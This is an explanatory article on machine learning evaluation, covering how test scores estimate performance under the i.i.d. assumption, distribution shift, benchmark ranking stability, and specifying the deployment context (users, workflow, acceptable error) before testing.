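# Representative test data and deployment context in machine learning evaluation

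## What a test score estimates

A machine learning model's test score is its average performance on examples that played no part in building it. The model is a rule, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output, such as a recorded telephone call into a transcript or a question into an answer. Each example in the test set has an input and usually a reference answer, and the score is most often the share of inputs on which the model's output matches the reference. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the practice as one simple trick in which developers may do anything they like with the training data, and researchers then rank the resulting models on separate test data.

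A test score of 91% describes how a model did on one collection of examples. People usually read it as an estimate of how the model will do on new inputs, and there is an exact theory of when that reading holds.

### Expected loss and empirical loss

The theory starts with a loss function, which assigns a number to each kind of mistake. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, writes ℓ(y′, y) for the loss of predicting y′ when the right answer is y. When answers are either right or wrong, the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Speech researchers typically score a transcript by its word error rate, which Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, define as the number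 of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the reference. The telephone example below uses a cruder zero-one loss, which counts a call as right if the transcript has no error that changes what the caller asked for.

Now suppose that inputs and right answers come from a probability distribution p(x, y). One can picture it as an endless supply of calls in which every kind of call turns up with a fixed frequency. The expected loss of a model h is its average loss over the whole supply:

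L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

This is the number people care about, and nobody can compute it, because nobody holds the whole supply. An evaluator can compute the empirical loss, which is the average over the n examples in the test set:

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares estimating a classifier's error from a test set to finding the average height of a large population without measuring everyone in it.

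### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

We can link the two numbers by assuming that test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. Identical distribution makes the test score an unbiased estimate of L(h), so the scores from many test sets of the same kind would centre on the true value. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the one-line derivation: if every example comes from p, each has expected loss L(h), and so does the average of n of them.

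That is little comfort to someone with a single test set. A test set of one call gives an unbiased estimate too, as Seldin points out, and its score is always 0% or 100%. Independence is what limits the damage. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, bounds the chance that an average of independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, strays far from its expectation:

P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

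Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 independent examples, the margin is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) applies the inequality in this way to the error rate of a fixed model. Because the margin is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many examples.

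The formula does not include the model's size, its training data or the shape of p, and this generality largely explains why the practice is standard. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that theorems that try to guarantee a deep network's performance in advance, from its training data, would require perhaps trillions of examples. A fresh test set needs only thousands to estimate that performance.

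A test score is an unbiased estimate only if the evaluator fixes the model before anyone consults the test set. Seldin imagines a researcher who tests one method, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, and keeps the network because it scores better on the same test data. The network's score is a biased estimate, even if the data are still called a test set, because the researcher used them in choosing the model.

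The loss also needs an upper limit. Without one, cross-validation can pick the worse of two models even when its estimates are nearly unbiased, as Binette and Reiter (2024) show in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*. They fitted a linear model and a decision tree to 2,000 randomly chosen Californian census districts, out of 20,640, to predict house prices. They then compared the two by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out one example, fits a model to the rest and tests it on the held-out example. The linear model was much worse, with a typical error of about $200,000 against the tree's $74,000, but cross-validation picked it in 75% of repetitions. The linear model predicted prices in the negative millions for a few outlying districts of kinds missing from the training sample. Because squared error has no upper limit, those districts dominated its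 true average error.

Dependence between test examples is easier to miss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. In the reading test DROP, however, 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions. When Miller allowed for this, he got a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the formula that assumes independent questions. By that measure, the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Several calls from one speaker have the same effect, and Ferrer and colleagues warn that confidence intervals will be too narrow if the evaluator ignores who is speaking.

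### One system, two accents

Suppose a telephone transcription system is right on 95% of calls from people with accent A and on 75% of calls from people with accent B. Its developer draws 1,000 calls at random from an archive and gets 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The score is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%.

A company then installs the system on a line where 40% of callers belong to group A and 60% to group B. If the system does as well within each group as it did before, its accuracy on this line is

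0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%.

The 91% is a sound estimate of accuracy on calls like those in the archive. The calls may be independent, the model was fixed in advance, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. But in the last step of the textbook protocol, as Seldin states it, people use the model on new inputs from the same distribution p as the examples. The calls on the company's line come from a different distribution.

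The 8-point gap is the 40-point difference in group A's share multiplied by the 20-point difference in accuracy between the groups. If either difference were zero, the test average would be right, so a lopsided test set does not distort the average of a system that works equally well for every group. An evaluator who knows the accuracy in each group and the group shares in both the test set and deployment can correct the 91% by reweighting.

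*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions the test contains, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The company's 83% is neither the transcription system's benchmark accuracy, which concerns the 1,000 recordings, nor its generalized accuracy, which concerns the archive.

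Binette and Reiter borrow the word "estimand" from clinical trials, where it means the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. In their scheme, an evaluator has to state the population, how the data are obtained, the metric and how the results are combined before a score estimates anything definite. The choice of population can change which of two models looks better. They report that, on a test of whether language models follow formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama therefore scores higher overall only when more than about 53% of the questions are easy.

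### Error that shrinks and error that stays

The distance between a test score and the accuracy on the company's line splits into two parts:

score − 83% = (score − 91%) + (91% − 83%)

The first bracket is the random error that comes from which calls happened to be drawn from the archive, and it shrinks as n grows. The second comes from sampling the wrong population and does not depend on n. The table shows the effect of drawing larger samples from the same archive, assuming the score stays at 91%.

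| Calls from the archive | Hoeffding margin, 95% confidence | Interval around the score | Accuracy on the company's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 86.7% to 95.3% | 83% |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 89.6% to 92.4% | 83% |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 points | 90.6% to 91.4% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | 90.9% to 91.1% | 83% |

Every interval misses 83%, and those from larger samples look more reliable because they are narrower. Survey statisticians call this the Big Data Paradox, a name from Meng (2018), who summarized it as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, derives how the problem grows with sample size, n. If people's chance of answering a poll correlates with the answer they would give, and the poll reaches a constant fraction of the population,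 then the number of standard errors between the result and the truth grows with √n. The transcription score follows the same pattern, lying about 9 standard errors from 83% with 1,000 calls and about 88 with 100,000.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. The larger one, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was a nonprobability sample, meaning that its respondents were not drawn at random with known chances of selection. It overstated uptake by 37% on average. A designed survey with a median of 2,700 respondents was off by 14%. The researchers could measure these errors because a government portal published vaccination figures. Someone with only the larger survey would have seen narrow intervals and nothing to indicate the error.

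### Kinds of shift and the deployment context

Researchers call a difference between two data distributions a distribution shift. Kimura and Hino define the types of shift between training data and test data, and the same definitions apply to shifts between test data and real use. They first split the distribution into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) gives which answers are correct for that input.

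Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The move from the archive to the company's line is an example, because recordings of accent B become three times as common but the correct transcript of any given recording doesn't change.

In a conditional shift, p(y|x) itself changes. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes call this concept shift, a change in the mechanism that connects inputs to answers. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* traces it to changes in what the labels mean. Suppose the company launches a product whose name sounds exactly like an ordinary word. The same sounds now need a different transcript, so a system that used to transcribe them correctly gets them wrong. Old archive calls cannot reveal this, however they are mixed, because their reference transcripts follow the old usage.

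Label shift, or target shift, is a change in how often each answer occurs while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. It suits problems where the answer causes the input. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of diseases, which cause symptoms. Similarly, a week of billing faults would bring more refund requests to the phone line without changing how callers pronounce "refund".

The 83% figure was based on the assumption that accuracy on group B would still be 75% on the new line. If the archive's B speakers called from quiet offices and the company's call from the street, accuracy within the group will fall. When the input is the full recording, this is also covariate shift, because noisy recordings have become more common. An evaluator who has only accent labels will see accuracy on group B fall without being able to tell why, and adjusting the mix of accents will not account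 for the drop.

Street noise and handsets belong to the deployment context, which is the users, place, time, equipment, workflow and decisions that surround a system in use. Some parts of this context affect performance through the inputs, while others change the loss. In Seldin's example, a fire alarm is installed in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire costs the house and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000. If the house were worth 10,000,000, the best prediction strategy might change, even with the same smoke and fires. Ferrer and colleagues define an application as a use-case that determines both the relevant data and the metric, so they count two speaker-search tools as separate applications if their errors have different consequences. Similarly, a transcription system's accuracy is 83% whether an agent is also listening to the call or software cancels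 orders based on the transcript, but a wrong transcript does much more harm in the second case.

### Whether the assumption survives generative AI

Some researchers would abandon the i.i.d. assumption for models that produce open-ended text. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that the assumption is "broken beyond repair" for these models. The first reason it gives is that test examples should differ from anything in the training data, and drawing both from the same distribution works against this.

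Developers often split one dataset at random into training and test parts. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) describes as the field's "grossest assumption" the belief that accuracy on data i.i.d. with the training data reliably signals real-world performance. This is a good objection to the practice, but it doesn't affect the statistics above. Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed model and independent examples from the distribution that the score is supposed to describe, which need not be the training distribution.

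The competitions paper also argues that there are so many possible texts that testing whether two distributions over them are equal is nearly meaningless. That seems right for whole distributions over strings. But an evaluator who can sample at random from real use does not need such a test, and one who cannot may still be able to compare coarser properties such as accent or language.

The paper's point about dependence is harder to answer. In a chat, each reply builds on the ones before it, so replies are not independent examples. Treating each whole conversation as the unit partly solves this problem, much as Miller treats all the questions on one passage as a cluster. But a model's replies also influence what the user types next, so two models on the same service will face different inputs, and there is no single fixed p from which to sample a test set for both.

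## What standard evaluation leaves out about people and settings

Researchers test models on held-out data partly because of statistical theory. The practice also gave funders a way to measure progress and researchers an easy way to compare methods. Neither purpose required anyone to say who would use the model or where.

### How the held-out test became the norm

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace many of the principles of benchmarking to Bill Highleyman, who wrote a doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition in 1959 and mailed his dataset to other researchers. Benchmarking spread much later, under pressure from the US defence agency DARPA. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA supported, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Projects like this kept falling short of their promises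 and government funding fell, so DARPA's staff had to work out whether the projects had made progress.

In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework. Participants worked on the same narrowly defined problem with the same public training data, and evaluators scored their models on unseen data. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) names Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA as central to the framework's development, notably in speech recognition and machine translation.

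According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), frequent, inexpensive scoring let researchers pursue rapid small gains instead of waiting for an occasional evaluation, and clearly defined tasks made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. The senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables. One of them summed up the agency under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics". Some regretted the lost appetite for risk, while others thought the field had needed measurement to move on from elegant techniques that performed poorly.

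Researchers had long split data into training and test sets. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the new practice was reusing one dataset as a shared benchmark. David Aha, then a graduate student, made this easy by creating the UCI repository, where anyone could download datasets.

A held-out set also exposes overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training examples and does worse on new ones. The competitions described in Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) weaken this check in the way Seldin warned of, because teams see the score of every model they submit on the same hidden data.

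A contest is fair if every entrant faces the same test. The test does not have to resemble any particular place of use.

### Judging a method and judging an application

Ben Hutchinson and four colleagues at Google Research begin *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* by asking whether a model is good enough and whether it is better than some alternative. They distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which is used to judge the learning method that produced the model, from application-centric evaluation, which is used to predict what will happen when the model enters a setting that contains people and other technology. The second kind needs a stated purpose. They compare this to judging whether something is "a good glass", which depends on whether a toddler will drink from it or someone will use it to serve wine to their boss.

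To see which kind researchers practise, they read 200 papers: 100 from ACL, a leading conference on language processing (2017 to 2021), 75 from the computer vision conference CVPR (2019 to 2021), and 25 from MICCAI, a conference on computer vision in medical imaging (2021). Of the 200, 195 evaluated a machine learning model.

| Papers reporting | Language (97) | Vision (98) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|
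| Test data i.i.d. with the training data | 78 | 97 | 175 |
| Other test data | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars or similar | 10 | 16 | 26 |

At least 33 papers used both kinds of test data, so the counts overlap. A system trained on texts about earthquakes, for example, might be tested on "other" data such as texts about floods. Few papers broke their results down by group, and none included a fairness analysis. Only 13% gave error bars, so readers of the rest could not judge even the random error in the scores.

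The survey covers published research up to 2021, and companies may test differently before releasing a product. Hutchinson and colleagues also accept that i.i.d. test data make sense for studying how well a method generalises. They are concerned about application developers who use the same procedure for a different purpose.

### Six assumptions between an application and a score

Hutchinson and colleagues identify six simplifying assumptions that people make when they use test accuracy to decide whether a model suits an application. The initial goal is to understand the model together with the people and technology around it, which they call its ecosystem. Each assumption replaces the previous goal with something easier to measure. Their example is a hypothetical app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries. In the table, X is the input, Y is the right answer and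 Ŷ is the model's prediction.

| Assumption | What the evaluator still examines | A question about the pantry app that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | The usefulness of the model in its ecosystem | Did blind people take part in the design? |
| Abstractability from context | Usefulness as a function of Ŷ, X and Y | Can a person help when the model is uncertain? |
| Input myopia | Usefulness as a function of Ŷ and Y | Does the model get uncommon groceries wrong more often? |
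| Quantifiability | The average of one number per prediction | Should each user count equally, or each image? |
| Equivalent failures | The share of correct predictions in use | Could a mix-up expose someone to a dangerous allergen? |
| Test data validity | The share of correct predictions on the test set | Do the test photographs resemble those that blind people take? |

The paper uses informal notation and does not estimate how much each step loses. In some applications, a step may lose almost nothing. For example, treating failures as equivalent is accurate if every error does the same amount of harm. The chain is most useful as a list of claims that an evaluator should be able to defend.

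An evaluation that assumes **abstractability from context** leaves out what people and software do with a prediction. Suppose two transcription systems each get 90 of 1,000 calls wrong, so both score 91%. One attaches low confidence to 70 of its 90 bad transcripts, and the company's software passes those calls to an agent, who corrects them. That leaves 20 bad transcripts, compared with 90 from the other system. The agent may also spend time checking good transcripts that the system flagged, and the score doesn't reflect that time either.

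Hutchinson and colleagues list several things lost at this step, including confidence scores and feedback from a model's outputs to its later inputs. Sometimes a system's own action prevents anyone from learning the right answer. If a lender turns down an applicant because a model predicts default, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid.

**Input myopia** means that the evaluator stops looking at the input once the model has made its prediction. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. This failure is far more dangerous when the pedestrian is crossing the road than when they are on the pavement, but a metric that uses only the right answer ("pedestrian") and the prediction ("no pedestrian") treats both cases alike.

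Suppose two detectors each miss 20 of 1,000 pedestrians and raise the same number of false alarms. One misses only people on the pavement, and the other misses only people in the road. They get the same score, even if the metric weights a missed pedestrian more heavily than a false alarm, because they make the same number of each error. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to go back to the images, record where each pedestrian was, and report results for the two places separately, which is a simple disaggregated evaluation.

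The assumption of **test data validity** failed for the telephone system, which scored 91% on its archive but 83% on the company's line. For the pantry app, the test set needs to represent the photographs users take as well as the groceries they own. A blind user cannot check the framing or focus on a screen, so a test set of neat product pictures may contain few of the blurred or badly cropped images that the app will receive. Using the app can also make the data differ from the test sample. If the app nudges people towards buying products that it recognises well, the contents of their pantries will change.

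Fixing one gap in an evaluation doesn't fix the others. For example, some robustness tests alter the test data but still only count correct answers, while some fairness evaluations compare error rates between groups without questioning the test data.

### Why rankings can survive a change of data

Researchers who compare learning methods have a good reply to much of this criticism. They need a test that ranks methods correctly, and the ranking may stay the same across many test sets even if the scores change. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay on benchmarks calls rankings, as opposed to scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

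The best-known evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of web photographs whose 1,000-class competition became the main measure of progress in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to make a new test set, ImageNetV2. They took Flickr images uploaded around the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed each class. They then tested existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

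| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Random variation in which images were drawn could explain only about one point of the drop. Overfitting to the old test set was a more plausible explanation, since researchers had reused it for nearly a decade. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had had the longest to tune to the old images. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. New accuracy was close to 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 60% would lose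 13.6 points and a model at 80% would lose 11.4. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tests whether small differences in how people selected images could explain a drop in accuracy on a new test set. It compares three versions of the new set, all drawn from the same pool and correctly labeled. Average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test set when the new images matched the originals on the share of workers who had selected each one. It was 3.2 points lower when at least 70% of workers had selected each image, and 2.1 points higher with the most frequently selected images. This spread of about 14 points was as large as the whole range of accuracy among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

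Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that the matching had been biased. After they remeasured the selection frequencies and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 (± 1.5) of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained. A score can therefore depend heavily on a detail of data collection that few readers would think to ask about.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how the order could survive such changes. Give each classifier a single number for its skill, s, and each image a number for its difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is

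α = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every score. But the classifier with the larger s always scores higher, whatever the values of μ and σ.

The model gives each classifier a single skill number, so it can't represent classifiers that are good at different things. Suppose a rival to the telephone system transcribes 88% of accent A calls correctly and 86% of accent B calls, compared with 95% and 75% for the original. The original is more accurate on the archive, where 80% of callers have accent A (91% to 87.6%), but the rival is more accurate on the company's line, where 40% do (86.8% to 83%).

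### When rankings transfer

Experiments are therefore needed to show how often real changes of setting behave like a change in difficulty. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. After they rescaled both accuracies with the inverse of Φ, the models often fell close to a straight line. R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. It was 0.984 for satellite images, where the new data came from later years and the score was for the region with the lowest accuracy. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

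Other shifts did not follow the pattern. For animal photographs from camera traps in new locations, R² was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among those trained from scratch. In a task of detecting tumours in tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and imaged the tissue. The variation remained after averaging ten training runs for each model, so a buyer could not have used the original scores to choose safely between these models.

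Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

*Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compares models that read images from a swallowed capsule camera. The models' ranking on the source data carried over to one outside dataset but not to another, and the rankings on the two outside datasets agreed only weakly with each other. One model came eighth on the source data and second on an outside dataset, so a hospital that shortlisted the top five on the source data would not have tried it.

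The defence is weaker still for language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts that rankings are stable when models are trained on the same data and tested on related tasks. But language models usually differ in their training data, and outsiders rarely know what those data were. Some models may have trained on tasks like those in a test, while others have not. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models' ranks typically differed by six or seven places between commonsense benchmarks and the practical tasks that such benchmarks might predict, and there was little overlap between the top three models on each.

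Zhang (2026) reports a broader comparison of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks was 0.52 on Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks therefore rank 24% of model pairs in opposite orders.

Much of the disagreement between model rankings on different benchmarks seems to come from how unequally the models are prepared for each one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing, and rankings then transferred well from one benchmark to another. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar effect on two mathematics tests, using a method that needs no separate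 training set.

This makes rankings useful again for comparing what models could achieve after adaptation. Zhang and colleagues still recommend direct testing to measure deployment-ready performance, which is what a company needs to know if it will use a model without adapting it. Its measurements then need to include any effect of the model's lack of practice at the company's task.

Language models can also rank similarly on synthetic and real data without any extra training. *SHELF* (2026) tests embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, on synthetic book data and on two collections about real books. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.6 between synthetic and real data, where 1 means an identical order, before running three of the four versions of the main task. All four versions met this minimum on both collections. An evaluator with a similar task could reasonably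 use synthetic data to shorten a list of candidate models.

### From the best model to one that is good enough

Even a perfectly stable ranking settles only one of the two questions Hutchinson and colleagues began with, whether a model is better than an alternative. It doesn't show whether the model is accurate enough for a particular application. Suppose an application needs 80% accuracy on images like those in ImageNet. Several models reach that on the original test set, but the best reaches only 72.2% on ImageNetV2, even though the models rank in almost the same order on both.

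If accuracy in the new setting rises linearly with accuracy in the old one, an evaluator could use that line to predict a model's accuracy in the new setting. But fitting the line requires testing several models on labelled data from the new setting, which already measures the new accuracy directly, at least for those models.

Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a similar distinction in their study of ImageNet. They find good support for inferring how models rank on other image tasks, but much weaker support for inferring their error rates. To justify using a model, they also require that the rule for turning its scores into a decision reflect the real costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful effects on the wider system. A ranking by average accuracy does not establish any of these conditions.

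Models are also often alternatives to people, whom a ranking of models leaves out. Recht and colleagues tested human accuracy on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that they had also rebuilt. People did not do significantly worse or better on the new images on which models did worst than on the original images. The models' accuracy on the full new test set fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. A model can therefore lose its lead over the people it was meant to replace without a change in its rank among models.

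## Defining the people, setting and decision a test must cover

To find out whether a model is good enough for an application, an evaluator should first write down the claim the evaluation is meant to support. "The transcription system is accurate on customer calls" is too vague, because the telephone system described earlier does much better on accent A than on accent B, so its accuracy depends on the customers' accents.

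A testable claim specifies the users, the people affected, the places, the period, the equipment, the workflow, the decision and the acceptable error. Suppose the telephone company wants its software to cancel orders based on a transcript, without an agent checking. It might state its claim as follows.

| Part of the claim | What the company writes | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Order-line agents, who see only the calls that the software passes to them | The test includes the rule for passing calls on |
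| People affected | Anyone with an order, including people whose relatives call for them | Recordings of account holders alone are not enough |
| Places | Every region the company delivers to | The test needs callers from each region |
| Period | January to June 2027 | Recordings include the names of current products |
| Equipment | Callers' own phones, indoors or on the street | Studio recordings do not count |
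| Workflow | The software cancels an order if the transcript contains a request to cancel | The evaluator scores cancellations as well as transcripts |
| Decision | Whether to switch on automatic cancellation | The evaluator also measures how often agents cancel wrongly |
| Acceptable error | Wrong cancellations on at most 1% of calls overall, and 2% in either accent group | The limits set a minimum number of calls |

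The last row shows why the error limit has to be set before the data are collected. If the software wrongly cancelled orders on exactly 1% of calls, 300 independent calls would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no wrong cancellations. A smaller test cannot support the 1% limit with 95% confidence, even if the software makes no mistakes. The 2% limit needs at least about 150 calls from each accent group.

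### Context specification

The company could fill in much of that table from its own documents. The workflow is harder to fill in, because written procedures may not describe what agents do when they are busy. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a process for finding out. The process turns people's loosely expressed concerns into constructs, which are properties, such as over-reliance or productivity, defined so that an evaluator can observe them.

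The team first lists the people who will use, operate, oversee or be subject to the system, and records its intended purpose and other foreseeable uses. The team also collects relevant policies and logs, and notes staffing constraints and any legal obligations.

**Elicitation** means asking those people what matters to them, through interviews, workshops, surveys or written exercises. Holmes and colleagues want it to bring out both documented rules and tacit knowledge, such as workarounds, incentives and time pressure. They suggest that a language model could summarise the documents, propose topics for discussion, and replace some of the elicitation when the team cannot reach people directly. But they add that uncovering tacit knowledge usually requires talking to the people who have it.

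In **systematisation**, the team groups and filters the answers and defines a construct for each remaining concern. The definitions must be neutral and precise enough that different readers interpret them the same way.

In the last activity, **preliminary operationalisation**, the team chooses provisional measures. For each construct, the team describes a linking mechanism, which is a plausible route from the system's behaviour to an outcome, and lists what someone could observe along the way. It also notes which evidence a computer test can provide and which requires watching people use the system.

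The team records all this in a **context brief**, along with the decisions that depend on the evaluation and whatever remains uncertain. The brief does not set final metrics, but it narrows the choice of methods. For example, if the team fears that workload will make people over-rely on the system, a test without people under that workload cannot detect the problem.

### A rail operator's hiring tool

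Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with a publicly owned rail operator that has 1,000 employees and recruits Rail Operations Controllers in 20 regions. The posts are safety-critical, attract many applicants and must be filled quickly. The operator is considering an outside supplier's tool that ranks applicants before interview and includes a chatbot that staff can question about them.

The first two columns of the table list the paper's concerns and constructs. The evidence for over-reliance comes from the paper's sample brief, and the other evidence is added here as illustration.

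| Concern | Construct | Observable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per completed shortlist, including corrections |
| Are employees relying on it too much and losing skills? | Over-reliance | How often, and in which direction, staff override rankings; whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who has to answer for a poor appointment, before and after the tool arrives |
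| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates by region and applicant group |

The over-reliance row depends on details of the workflow. Screeners may accept a ranking, override it or escalate it, but they are short of time and have started to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. They use the chatbot for borderline or surprising cases, and may form a fixed view of a candidate from its summary before reading the application. The ranking may also fail to account for a skill that controllers need, such as managing disruption on the railway. The brief therefore asks whether anyone records overrides and, if so, for the figures. It also asks for the order in which staff read the material and the gap between shortlisted candidates' skills and industry norms.

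To tell from an override rate whether people rely too much on a tool, an evaluator also needs to know how often the tool was wrong. Suppose screeners change 2 of 100 rankings. If experts with plenty of time would also have changed 2, the screeners may be relying on the tool sensibly. If the experts would have changed 20, the screeners are missing most of the tool's mistakes.

The rail operator is hypothetical, and nobody has yet reported using the process in a real deployment. Holmes and colleagues leave that to future work and expect it to be difficult, because many organisations lack the expertise to run good elicitation, their internal documents are often incomplete or out of date, and office politics may limit what staff will say or agree to record. The case for context specification is therefore still theoretical, with no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions than a simpler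 checklist would.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) makes context specification the first of six stages of evaluation, which continue through testing and analysis to long-term monitoring. Its example, also invented, is a classroom chatbot. School leaders and teachers worry about over-reliance, which the evaluators define as teachers and students deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. One observable sign is how often a teacher checks an AI-generated quiz against the required learning outcomes. The paper acknowledges that such work is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams may be unable to do it alone.

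### Evaluation remits

The idea of settling the purpose first is much older. In 1993, Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers of the University of Cambridge published a report on evaluating language-processing systems, followed in 1995 by a book, *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*. According to a digest of the report in *CLARE*, they found that evaluators were often unclear about exactly what they were evaluating, and paid too little attention to the environments in which systems worked.

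*Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (Sparck Jones, 1994) describes a written evaluation remit, which states the motivation and goal of the evaluation, its perspective (financial, for example), whose interest prompted it and who will use the findings. The evaluator then decides what kind of test the goal requires, such as a snapshot of current performance or an experiment, and what to compare the results with.

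Sparck Jones writes two remits for the same imaginary system to show how much depends on the remit. The system, PlanS, teaches architecture students to design houses. Students draw a plan, type questions in ordinary English and receive a critique.

In one evaluation, the head of department wants to know whether PlanS helps students to grasp planning concepts quickly. The evaluator measures how long students take to produce an acceptable design and compares their times with those of the previous year's best students. In the other, teachers want to know whether typing in English works better than choosing from menus. The evaluator has to build a menu version, train substitute students to the right level, give them one version or the other, and ask judges to rate the students' plans. The learning times from the first evaluation would provide almost no information about the menus, even though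 both evaluations involve the same system and type of student.

The book also distinguishes a system from its "set-up", which is the system plus the setting in which people use it. In machine translation, for example, evaluators can judge the quality of the raw output or how easily human editors can correct it. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a report on a talk by Sparck Jones, adds that starting with the remit is practical because it costs little to write, whereas reference answers and test procedures can be very expensive.

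Remits and context briefs have much in common, but they have different strengths. A remit requires the evaluator to choose a standard of comparison early, while Holmes and colleagues leave that choice to a later stage. Context specification adds a way to collect answers from other people, rather than relying on what the evaluator already knows.

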